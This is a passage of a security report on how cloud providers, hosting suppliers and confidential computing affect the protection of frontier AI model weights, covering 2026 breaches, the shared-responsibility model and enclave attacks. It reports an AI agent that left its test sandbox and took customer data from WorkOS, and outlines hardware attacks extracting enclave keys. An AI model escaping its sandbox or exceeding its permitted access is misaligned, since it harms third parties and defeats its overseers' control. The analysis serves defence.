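Uber had built a separate cloud environment to share data with its supplier. On 7 October, someone used the supplier's valid credentials to read drivers' licence details there, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its own credentials a day earlier, but Uber heard from its supplier only on 9 October and then cut the connection. Inc. Russia reports that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers.

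The attack on Cursor, which makes an AI coding program, went through more stages. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. The attacker used this key to copy the records, some of which still contained credentials. The attacker used those credentials to reach other business software that Cursor used, and a stolen internal credential finally let the attacker replace a file in Cursor's extension store.

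The file was a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. For about 11 hours on 29 October, Cursor's store offered it as a normal update. It tried to install a hidden way to log in to the user's computer, and up to 5,000 people received it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). The magazine does not report a breach at Anthropic.

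An attack like this could reach an engineer at a frontier lab without compromising the lab's cloud provider or login service. A lab that let its staff install the extension from Cursor's store would have inherited risk from Cursor, Fireworks and possibly Fireworks' host. But David points out that none of the companies has confirmed that one intrusion caused all three incidents.

### The incomplete model weights

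The Fireworks breach, unlike the cases at Microsoft and Okta, gave an outsider access to customers' model weights through the company that hosted them. Fireworks said the weights were incomplete and the exposure affected only a limited set of accounts. Fireworks specialises in openly available models, so the weights were probably from customers' adapted versions of public models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the second intrusion gave access to tens of thousands of files.

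The files may have been small, because customers often adapt a public model by training a set of extra numbers that can take up less than a gigabyte. Anyone can download the public model, so stealing the extra numbers may be enough to copy the customer's version. Copying a gigabyte takes less than a second at 10 gigabits per second, so files this small lack the protection that size gives a frontier lab's weights.

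The attackers seem to have wanted keys they could sell, and none of the companies reported that anyone had used the weights. A thief who wanted a particular model might have searched the same systems differently.

### WorkOS and OpenAI's forum

WorkOS sells software that companies use to log in their customers. In autumn 2026, it confirmed that a security researcher's AI agent had broken into an application used by WorkOS's sales and marketing teams. The agent left its isolated test environment while the researcher was testing it with ARTEX, a publicly available program for automated attacks. WorkOS said the researcher had not meant to attack the company.

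Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes several basic mistakes. The application ran on an old platform with weaker protection, and anyone on the internet could reach its programming interface. The interface accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for their own computers. Nothing limited how much data the agent could extract, and WorkOS's monitoring did not raise an alarm.

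The agent took customer data from the sales application, and the researcher later deleted it. The account describes no access to the login service, its signing keys or its users' accounts. WorkOS replaced the credentials for services connected to the application, presumably because the agent might have accessed them. Like the list of support users taken from Okta, the stolen data was probably most useful for choosing whom to deceive.

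OpenAI had a flaw more like those in Microsoft's token checks. In July 2026, the security company Hacktron found that sign-in tokens from OpenAI's forum also worked on employees' ChatGPT accounts. The flaw exposed internal code but not model weights. When one service accepts tokens meant for another, an intruder can attack the least protected service and use its tokens on a more valuable one. If a lab hires an outside company to run its forum, a break-in at that company could have the same effect.

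### Frontier labs and the breached hosts

None of the published accounts names a frontier lab as a customer of the six hosts in the table. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* lists Uber, Notion, Cursor and the legal technology company Harvey among Fireworks' customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are involved in the Railway case only because the attackers misused keys those companies had issued. A lab may still have used one of the hosts, since Fireworks alone has more than 10,000 customers and most of them have said nothing.

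An employee's personal use of a hosting company could also expose a lab that has no contract with that company. The intruder at Railway took tokens for users' accounts on GitHub, a service for storing code. If a lab engineer had linked a GitHub account to Railway for a personal project, and that account also had access to the lab's repositories, the stolen token might have given the intruder access to them too. A lab can prevent this by limiting which outside applications may connect to its code.

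The breaches are also relevant to the labs' newest suppliers. Fireworks, founded in 2022 and valued by investors at $17.5 billion in July 2026, was breached even though it had more time and money to build its security than a newly launched host such as Anthropic's supplier Volta. The comparison is limited because, unlike Zeabur's and Railway's customers, a lab that rents whole buildings does not share machines with other customers. But the lab would still depend on the host's internal credentials, and Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI all traced their October breaches to credentials.

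One of OpenAI's suppliers has also been breached, though it was not a host. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's API. The data included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and organisation numbers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users*. The data contained no passwords, keys or conversations. The incident began on 9 November, and OpenAI received a copy of the affected data 16 days later. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel in its live services, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them.

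## The shared-responsibility model and its limits

After an intruder decrypted the keys that Railway's customers had stored, Railway repaired its systems, but each customer had to replace its own keys. Cloud providers try to divide such work in advance with the shared-responsibility model, which lists the security tasks that belong to the provider and those that belong to the customer. Each large provider publishes its own version, and the versions mostly agree.

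### How the providers divide the work

Amazon was explaining the shared-responsibility model to government customers by 2011. C.J. Moses, then deputy security chief at Amazon Web Services (AWS), told a conference, "Everything from the hypervisor down is my problem," and said the rest was the customer's, according to Route Fifty's *How NASA lab, Amazon share security responsibilities in the cloud* (2011).

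AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security duties between AWS and the customer according to the service. For rented virtual machines, AWS protects the buildings, the servers and the software that divides the servers into virtual machines. The customer updates the operating system inside the virtual machine, manages its own applications and configures the firewall. For the storage service S3 and the database service DynamoDB, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer chooses the encryption options and decides who gets access.

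Google and Microsoft sort services into broad types. A customer can rent machines, storage and networks (infrastructure as a service), run its own code on a platform the provider manages (platform as a service) or use finished software such as email (software as a service). The following table combines the current descriptions by AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and assumes that the customer uses the provider's login service.

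| What needs protection | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, and decisions about who may use it | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Laptops and phones of the customer's staff | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| The application | Customer | Shared | Provider |
| The operating system under the application | Customer | Usually provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor, servers and buildings | Provider | Provider | Provider |
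| Control plane | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Login service and its signing keys | Provider | Provider | Provider |

The last two rows are inferences. AWS accepts responsibility for the hardware, software, networks and facilities that run its services. This responsibility must include the control plane and the machines that sign tokens, because customers can't maintain either. Moses's short rule left this unclear because both run above or beside a hypervisor, in the part he assigned to customers.

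The training text *Describe the shared responsibility model* makes the customer responsible for managing its users, roles and policies, and the provider responsible for running the authentication platform, such as Entra ID. A lab therefore decides which engineer may open a checkpoint, and the provider must prevent anyone else from obtaining a token in that engineer's name.

A lab normally uses all three types of service at once. It trains models on rented machines, keeps checkpoints in managed storage and logs its staff in through ready-made software. Google Cloud lists this mix as one of the difficulties of the shared-responsibility model, because the customer has to work out how different services' controls interact. A lab may do nearly all the security work on its training machines and still depend on a login service where it does very little.

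Microsoft has extended the shared-responsibility model to AI services. It secures the infrastructure, model hosting and the platform's safeguards. The customer, meaning the company that uses the model, protects its own data and guards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to manipulate the model. A lab whose model Microsoft sells is neither the user nor the host, so the protection of its weights depends on a separate agreement with Microsoft.

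### Who was responsible for the Microsoft and Okta breaches

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warns that the line between the provider's and the customer's responsibilities "isn't always clear-cut". The Storm-0558 and Okta breaches are good test cases because investigators and victims have published many of the causes. Microsoft's mail service and Okta's login service are both finished software, so the right-hand column of the table above applies. Although Okta did not write that column, its customers had much the same duties.

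| Cause | Responsible under the model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys | Microsoft | It runs the login service |
| A signing key left Microsoft's systems by an unknown route | Microsoft | It stores the keys |
| An engineer from a newly bought company connected an infected laptop | Microsoft | It manages its own staff and their devices |
| The mail service did not compare the issuers | Microsoft | It wrote the application |
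| The Commerce Department lacked the detailed mailbox log | Disputed | Microsoft sold the log only with a premium licence, which the department had not bought |
| An intruder took over a support contractor's computer in 2022 | Okta | It chose the contractor and gave it access |
| A service account's password was in an employee's personal Google account | Okta | The account belonged to its support system |
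| Support files contained working session cookies | Disputed | Customers uploaded the files and Okta stored them |
| Okta's investigators overlooked the downloads | Okta | It kept the logs and searched them |
| Cloudflare failed to replace four stolen credentials | Cloudflare | It managed those accounts |

Seven of the ten causes were the provider's responsibility and one was a customer's. This split is not evidence about cloud breaches in general, since the cases were chosen because the providers failed. But the cases show that a customer could have done everything it was responsible for and still lost its data.

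The missing issuer check also shows that responsibility for a mistake depends on who owns the application. If a lab had built its own tool with the software kit that Microsoft's mail developers used and left out the check, the lab would have been responsible under the shared-responsibility model, even though Microsoft had supplied the kit.

Responsibility for the cookies in the support files is harder to assign. Okta could point out that its instructions warned customers to remove cookies, and that customers always remain responsible for their data and accounts. Google Cloud, for example, makes users of finished software responsible for "the data that you choose to store in the application". A customer could answer that it uploaded the file only because Okta asked for it, that Okta ran the system the intruder copied it from, and that Okta's login service accepted the cookie from a stranger's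 computer.

Both arguments fit the shared-responsibility model, so each side can reasonably expect the other to act. The customer has the better case in practice, because the identity provider can recognize its own cookies and could cancel the recorded session as soon as the file arrived. A lab that wants this protection would have to ask for it in its contract.

### Duties without a way to check them

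The shared-responsibility model defines who does which work but does not measure how well they do it. For example, Microsoft was still responsible for its signing keys after it stopped replacing them.

Customers have few ways to check a cloud provider's controls for themselves. AWS refers customers who want to verify its controls to its compliance documents. Google Cloud tells customers they can show auditors the controls they inherit from Google, such as default encryption, as evidence of their own security. A lab could therefore pass an audit partly because of controls that neither the lab nor its auditor had tested.

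A customer has to know what to ask a provider, and even officials with unusual access can miss important facts. John Sherman, the Defense Department official who had not heard of Microsoft's digital escorts, was better placed than almost any other customer to find out about them. He was a member of the Cyber Safety Review Board when it questioned Microsoft about Storm-0558. The escorts were outside the Board's review, and the Board said Microsoft had cooperated fully.

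### Logs that cost extra or do not exist

A provider can meet all its duties under the model and still charge for the records a customer needs to detect an intruder. The State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion using a log available only with a premium licence. The Board found that other providers also sold detailed logs as paid extras and wrote that this "course of business should stop."

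For some important data, customers could not buy logs at all. Microsoft's customer logs also did not record which tokens an intruder had obtained by using other tokens, so a victim could not easily follow the intruder from one service to the next. An intruder who exploited the Entra ID flaw that Mollema found in 2025 could have read a tenant's directory without leaving an entry in the tenant's logs.

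The Board recommended that a task force led by CISA set a minimum standard for logging. Providers would log every access to a customer's business data, including their own access, keep the logs for at least six months, and give them to customers at no extra charge. For a lab, the entries about the provider's own access would be the most useful, because they could show that an engineer at the provider had opened a checkpoint. They would probably not show someone copying the weights from a machine's memory, since that bypasses the storage service.

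Microsoft changed its practice before the Board reported. In July 2023, it announced that customers with standard licences would get more detailed logs at no extra cost, and that it would keep their audit logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The Board acknowledged the change by writing that Microsoft had charged for such logs "until recently".

Customers still have to analyse the free logs, and the Board expected many to need additional tools. This is a smaller obstacle for a frontier lab, which can afford analysts and use its own models to sort the entries, but the lab still cannot analyse events that the provider did not record.

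### Flaws that providers fix quietly

Cloud providers have often left flaws in their own services out of the CVE catalogue because they can fix them without customers' help. In this view, a notice would only add to the long list of warnings that security teams have to read.

The Board disagreed. It argued that customers need to know about such flaws to judge the risk of relying on a provider, and it wanted providers to publish all of them. Customers may also have work to do after the provider fixes a flaw. They did with Mollema's flaw, which they learned of seven weeks after Microsoft had fixed it.

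Disclosure has improved since the Board's report. Microsoft has disclosed dozens of cloud flaws that required no action from customers. Google announced in November 2024 that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud even when customers had nothing to install. Both Apigee flaws described earlier have CVE entries, but the Azure Cosmos DB flaw does not.

A lab that compares providers by counting their published flaws could also be misled, because a company that reports every flaw will look worse than one that reports only a few. It would be more useful to ask each provider which flaws it publishes, how soon after the repair it publishes them, and whether it says what period its search for abuse covered.

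### Notice that comes late or goes to someone else

Google Cloud acknowledges that customer and provider duties during an incident "aren't easily defined". In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft notified the Commerce Department a week after the State Department had reported the intrusion. Microsoft waited to contact CISA until it could confirm more details, but CISA contacted Microsoft first. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft then confirmed that it had already noticed CISA imitating the intrusion in a test tenant. On 11 July, Microsoft named the Commerce Department in a public blog post without warning the department first.

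Providers have a reason to wait before issuing a warning, since an early one can be wrong, and British investigators lost two days following Microsoft's first theory. The Board said providers should state from the start what they know and what they don't. A lab could act on even an uncertain warning by cancelling its staff's sessions or temporarily blocking access to its weights, as long as a false alarm would not do it too much harm.

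Legal limits caused further delay. The intruders had entered some government employees' personal accounts, and Microsoft could not at first give their employer the employees' names. It suggested that the government obtain a warrant. Microsoft gave the FBI a list of affected accounts on 10 July, more than three weeks after the State Department's call.

The same limits could affect a lab. If an intruder broke into an engineer's personal account, the provider would warn the engineer, who might mistake the warning for spam, as several victims did in 2023. The lab might hear nothing, even though a break-in to a personal account can also put an employer at risk. For example, the password used to get into Okta's support system probably leaked from a personal account.

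The Board proposed a phone alert that victims would recognise at once, like the "amber alerts" that American authorities send about missing children. It also wanted providers to check that people in sensitive positions had received their warnings. It was thinking mainly of government officials, but a provider could do the same for the few people who can approve access to a lab's weights.

### Contracts that limit damages

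If the provider fails to do its part, what the customer can recover depends on the contract. The large providers' standard terms typically cap damages at roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and they exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Some caps count only what the customer paid for the service that failed.

The protection a liability cap gives a lab can depend greatly on which of the lab's payments the cap is based on. Suppose a lab pays a provider $2 million a year for logins and $3 billion a year for computing, and a flaw in the login service leads to the theft of a model that cost $1 billion to train. A cap equal to a year's login fees would cover 0.2 per cent of the training cost, while a cap equal to all the lab's payments for the year would cover the whole cost, if a court accepted training cost as the measure of the loss.

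Labs with contracts this large negotiate their own terms and rarely publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how well any of them is covered. Large customers can often negotiate a higher liability limit for data breaches. The provider also risks losing a valuable customer, which may be a stronger incentive than paying damages.

Money would only partly repair the harm from stolen weights, because a lab cannot recall the copies, and people who never signed the contract might suffer if the thief removed the model's safety training.

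### Certificates that did not prevent the breaches

Customers who cannot inspect a provider often rely on certificates. Microsoft and Okta both held certificates for ISO 27001, a widely used international standard for managing security, when the intruders got in. To award one, an auditor checks whether the company has a system for identifying risks and applying controls. The auditor normally looks at samples and does not search for every old key or missing line of code.

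The US government has its own, more detailed scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011 to give federal agencies a common way of assessing cloud services. But the Board concluded that the government's requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance", so a provider could meet them and still have the kind of weakness that Storm-0558 exploited.

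The Board wanted FedRAMP to re-examine services it had authorised long ago, particularly those that many agencies had since adopted. It also recommended a group of technical advisers, special reviews of the most important services and free logs of access to sensitive data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would add the Board's advice on login systems to the list of controls it writes, which FedRAMP uses.

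Certificates can still expose a careless new host that has no record of who holds its keys, which gives a lab a reason to reject it. They are less useful for choosing among large providers, which all have them. A lab also needs to check the certificate's scope, which may include the provider's main cloud but not its support system, a newly bought company or a building that opened last month.

### The case for the model

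Many of these complaints are about things the model was not designed to do. Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2015) divided security work into seven areas, from classifying data to protecting buildings. Microsoft said the paper would show potential customers where the company's work ended and theirs began. Customers need a contract or an insurance policy to get compensation, and an audit to get proof that the work was done well.

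The division of responsibility also prevents mistakes. A company that assumes its provider updates everything may leave an old operating system running on a rented machine for years. Google Cloud claims that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, meaning wrong settings, many of which the customer chooses. The Cloud Security Alliance report it cites is weak support for that claim, because it lists misconfiguration third among cloud threats. Even if customers cause most breaches, a provider's mistake can expose thousands of organisations, while a customer's usually exposes one.

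Microsoft argues that organisations with their own data centres often leave security work undone because they lack the money or staff, and that moving to the cloud lets the provider do some of this work while they concentrate on the rest. This is probably right for a small company or a town council. A frontier lab has far more money and expertise, but it would still need years to build and test its own data centres, hypervisor and login service. During that time it would rely on new software that few outsiders had examined.

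Customers who share a provider can also benefit from each other's detections. After the State Department reported an intrusion in 2023, Microsoft found 21 other victim organisations, most of which could not have discovered it themselves. A lab that ran its own login service would avoid the flaws that a provider's customers share, but it would miss warnings prompted by another customer's report.

Google has proposed an amendment that it calls "shared fate". Google Cloud concedes that the usual model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security outcomes" and promises to do more for them:

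- It publishes tested templates, called blueprints, that set up a customer's cloud environment with its recommended security settings already switched on.
- It offers tools that find wrong settings and watch for intruders, as well as confidential computing.
- With the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, it runs a programme, still in preview, in which customers can share an assessment of their own cloud security to get a quote for insurance.

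Most of these measures help customers with their own share of the security work. Safe default settings are an improvement, as BeyondTrust's experience with Okta suggests. But a blueprint does not protect Google's signing keys, and the insurance assessment examines the customer's environment, not Google's internal systems. Confidential computing is the exception, because it could reduce the need to trust the provider.

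### The dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board

Customers cannot inspect their providers. The Cyber Safety Review Board partly made up for this because it could question a company for months and publish what it learned. Microsoft corrected its inaccurate account of the signing key theft only after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Cyber Safety Review Board could not force anyone to testify and could review an incident only if the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA assigned it. The board completed three reviews. Its report on Microsoft made 25 nonbinding recommendations to Microsoft, other providers, standards bodies and the government. One asked providers to report every suspected state intrusion into their systems to the US government, even when no law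 required it. With such reports, the government could have warned a lab that rented from the same provider.

On 20 January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. A memo gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies and never finished. Lawfare noted that the administration kept the executive order that created the Board, so it could appoint new members. By November 2026, it had not announced any.

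Some criticism of the old Board had merit. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest, Hanson reports. Private-sector members could in principle judge a competitor or a customer. In the Microsoft review, however, none of the members from outside government worked for a rival cloud provider. They came from a bank, the telephone company Verizon and two non-profit organisations.

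Two months after the dismissal, Oracle and its critics were arguing about whether an intruder had breached Oracle Cloud. No body like the old Board existed to question Oracle and publish an answer, though the Board might not have received the case. When Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day in November 2026, Microsoft investigated the failure itself. It blamed a software defect, a surge of traffic and reduced capacity, and said there had been no attack.

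Members of Congress have proposed successors that would also cover AI. Senator Ed Markey's September 2026 proposal would create an independent board with the power to demand evidence. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill from November, would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Both went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

CISA would need enough staff for such work, and for the yearly check of providers that the Board recommended. A hearing in November 2026 revealed that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House said CISA had since added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more.

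### Which rules cover a provider's service to a lab

FedRAMP applies to the services that federal agencies use. If a provider offers a lab's model to agencies through an authorised service, FedRAMP's requirements help protect the copy of the weights there. They do not apply to the commercial data centre where the lab trained the model or to copies that serve private customers, though the lab may benefit if the provider uses the same improved software in its government and commercial services.

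European financial regulators can examine some providers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets them designate technology suppliers as critical to financial firms, inspect those suppliers and recommend changes. In November 2025, they designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Inspecting a login service that banks and AI labs both use could reveal a risk to both groups, but the regulators would have little reason to inspect an AI data center that serves only a lab.

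A broader EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers most cloud and data-centre companies that offer services in the EU, whoever their customers are. These companies must manage security risks and send the authorities a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Of these rules, NIS2 comes closest to covering a provider's service to an AI lab. But its requirements are general and don't specify a level of protection for model weights, and it probably does little for an American lab that rents machines in Texas.

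Britain has similar layers of regulation. Regulations from 2018 require cloud services to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and a bill introduced in November 2025 proposed extending them to large data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. A separate 2023 law lets the Treasury place suppliers under the supervision of the financial regulators if their failure could threaten the financial system. This supervision covers the suppliers' services to financial firms, not to AI labs.

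The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. A lab that rents its data centres is therefore legally responsible for protecting buildings and machines that other companies own and run. To meet that duty, it has to obtain the necessary protections from its providers by contract or find technical ways to depend on them less.

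## Confidential computing as a way to exclude the provider

Confidential computing aims to stop a provider from reading a lab's weights, rather than penalising it afterwards as a contract can. The lab encrypts the weights before uploading them, and they stay encrypted on the provider's disks and networks. Only a protected area inside a processor, called an enclave, can decrypt them. The provider owns the processor and can switch it off, but the hardware keeps the hypervisor and the provider's administrators out of the enclave's memory.

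Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes confidential computing as a separation of three roles, in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it and the customer controls the data. The model's weights must still be decrypted inside the enclave. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Pattern Labs, a security company, now publishes as Irregular.

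### How the enclave gets the key

A lab can't send its decryption key to any machine that claims to contain an enclave, because the provider could make that claim from an ordinary computer. The hardware must first prove what it is running. In outline, the exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works like this:

1. The provider starts an enclave with a program the lab has approved. As each part of the software loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the part. It combines the fingerprints into one measurement by repeating *m*(new) = *H*(*m*(old), *H*(part)), where *H* is the hash function.
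2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one.
3. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the measurement and the enclave's public key.
4. The lab's key management service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
5. If both are correct, the service encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The provider carries the message but can't read it.
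6. The enclave recovers the decryption key and decrypts the weights.

A provider could copy a genuine attestation and send it to the lab from another machine, but because the attestation contains the original enclave's public key, only that enclave could read the reply. If the provider replaced the key with its own, the signature would no longer match.

The exchange therefore depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret. Anyone who stole that key could forge an attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist, much as Storm-0558 forged login tokens with Microsoft's key.

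If the attestation works, many of the intrusions described earlier would yield much less. An intruder with a forged login token might still download a checkpoint, and a control-plane engineer might still copy the disk it is on, but both would get an encrypted file. Neither could get the decryption key, because the key service releases it only to an approved enclave. Confidential computing would not help against the thieves who used stolen customer keys at Railway, because anyone with a valid customer key can query the model. It also would not stop a provider from deleting the encrypted files.

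### Extending the enclave to AI chips

Several CPUs support enclaves. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves, which rely on its own Nitro system. Frontier models run mainly on specialised AI chips called accelerators, so the protection has to cover those chips and the connections to them.

Nvidia supports confidential computing on its H100 and H200 GPUs and on the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the GPU produces its own attestation and releases the keys for an encrypted connection only after that attestation passes verification. An enclave on the CPU then decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for transfer and sends them to the GPU.

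Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which only the accelerator has the key. The main processor forwards data it can't read, so the lab no longer has to trust the main processor's enclave.

Large models need several accelerators, which constantly exchange results. To protect this traffic on the H100 generation, Nvidia gave one customer a whole group of connected chips. Blackwell can encrypt the connections instead, so that customers can share a larger group. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on B300 chips and found that attestation doesn't yet let a customer verify the routes between the chips or the provider's software that sets them. Encryption should limit what a false route could reveal.

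According to *CloakLM* (2026), an Nvidia accelerator holds the weights in readable form because encrypting its memory would slow every calculation. Access controls limit which programs can read them. Yin and Wang also say the memory is unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted even in this memory, but they did not test any security property. The memory is in the same package as the processor, so tapping it is presumably harder than tapping an ordinary memory module.

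Anthropic serves its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on Nvidia's, as Lockwood notes, so Nvidia's confidential computing feature could protect only some copies of its models. For accelerators without such a feature, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching the chip to an enclave on the main processor. They warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel unencrypted between the enclave and the chip.

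### A reference design for serving a model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers inference, or running a trained model to answer requests. Inside the enclave, a program called the loader decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answers. A second program outside the enclave passes messages between the loader, the storage service and the key service. The same loader can run many models. It contains no secrets, because the provider can reverse-engineer it.

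The attestation identifies the loader but can't show that the loader is safe. If an approved loader has a bug that leaks the weights, the hardware will still sign a correct attestation for it. The lab therefore needs to read the loader's code, and so does the provider, which wants to be sure that the loader doesn't copy its customers' questions.

Even if the source code is trustworthy, whoever compiles it into a runnable program could add something. The paper's preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, so the lab and the provider can each build the loader and compare the results. Outside libraries can also introduce flaws, so the paper recommends including as few as possible.

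They discuss three places for the key management service:

- The provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider could use it to decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the lab's administrator account could do the same by editing one access rule.
- A service on a machine the lab controls, perhaps at another provider, removes that risk. The lab must then build it securely and check attestations correctly, which is difficult.
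- A service inside the enclave keeps the key there from the moment of its creation. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but some current enclaves have no permanent storage in which to keep a key.

The lab can also keep the key service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to load the weights. An intruder would then have fewer opportunities to request the key.

Old loaders are another danger. If the lab replaces a flawed loader but leaves the old one's measurement on the approved list, an intruder can start the old loader, pass the attestation check and exploit the flaw. Microsoft made a similar mistake when it failed to retire its 2016 signing key.

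The design protects only the copies of the model that run inside enclaves. It does not cover training, and a readable checkpoint or backup elsewhere would be an easier target for a thief. The paper mentions two remedies. A lab could destroy the readable copies once it has encrypted the finished model, or it could train the model inside an enclave from the start.

### The cost in speed

Two groups measured how much confidential computing slows Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work at companies in the confidential-computing business.

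| Workload | Chips | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, well configured | B200 | About 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving, badly configured | B200 | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving, before special tuning | B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Training on eight chips | B200 | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The groups agree that the calculations themselves hardly slow down. Yin and Wang found that the B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The delay comes from moving data and commands across encrypted connections.

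Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing increased the time needed to send one task to the accelerator from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Their test program sent about 181 tasks to produce each step of an answer, and each step took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. When they bundled the tasks together, each step took 1.04 times as long.

Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the loss in one test by changing a single setting. Loading a model with about 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with a loader they adapted to the encrypted connection. They ran most of their tests only once, so their exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Their results probably show what a lab would lose at first, while Asad and Grunseid's results probably show what it could reach after careful tuning.

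For a lab with 100,000 accelerators, a 3 per cent loss would equal the output of 3,000 of them. The training result is harder to extrapolate to frontier scale, because Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 40 billion parameters on a single server, whereas frontier training uses thousands of chips in many servers. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

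### What labs say about using it

In May 2024, OpenAI proposed six security measures for advanced AI, including trusted computing for accelerators. According to The Decoder's summary, it wanted a way to verify each chip cryptographically and keep model weights encrypted until they load. OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, later called for secure execution paths in processors and accelerators, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to bring outside hardware into line with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements".

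When Anthropic introduced its paper with Pattern Labs, it said it was "researching and building" such technology (Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*). In these statements, neither company claims that it already serves or trains a frontier model inside enclaves, and neither appears to have claimed it elsewhere.

Apple, Google and Meta already run related systems, according to the LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. These systems are mainly meant to keep users' conversations private from the company that runs the model. The post puts the probability that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027 at about 70 per cent, and points out that the same enclaves could protect the weights.

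Whether such a launch would exclude the cloud provider depends on who holds the key to the model weights. A lab could encrypt its users' questions all the way to the enclave and still keep that key in the provider's key service. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an open project, with a community called Tinfoil, that aims to protect both private data and proprietary models.

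### Cheap devices that read protected memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The board gave them access to the signals between the processor and its memory. A fourth attack, published in 2026, needed only software.

| Attack | Equipment | Processors affected | What the researchers obtained |
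|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Passive board, under $1,000 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Active board, under €50 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, and AMD servers | Access to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Passive board, under $1,000 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generations, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with Zen 5 | Intel keys for certifying attestations; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
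| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | None | AMD EPYC Milan | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys |

WireTap records the encrypted data as it passes. It used a board built from second-hand electronics (SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and extracted the key within 45 minutes (SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*). Battering RAM interferes with the signals so that the processor reaches a different memory location from the one it requested. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

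In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. They note that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment needed at about $170,000. They built theirs with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser (a device that records electrical signals).

The attack exploits a shortcut in the memory encryption. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To raise the limit to a terabyte, Intel chose a method that always turns the same data at the same location into the same encrypted data. An observer can't decrypt the data but can recognise when it repeats.

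That is enough to steal a signing key. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the signer picks a secret random number *k* for each signature. The signature consists of two values, *r* and *s*, that anyone can see. If *h* is the condensed message and *d* is the signing key, then *s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*, in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed public number.

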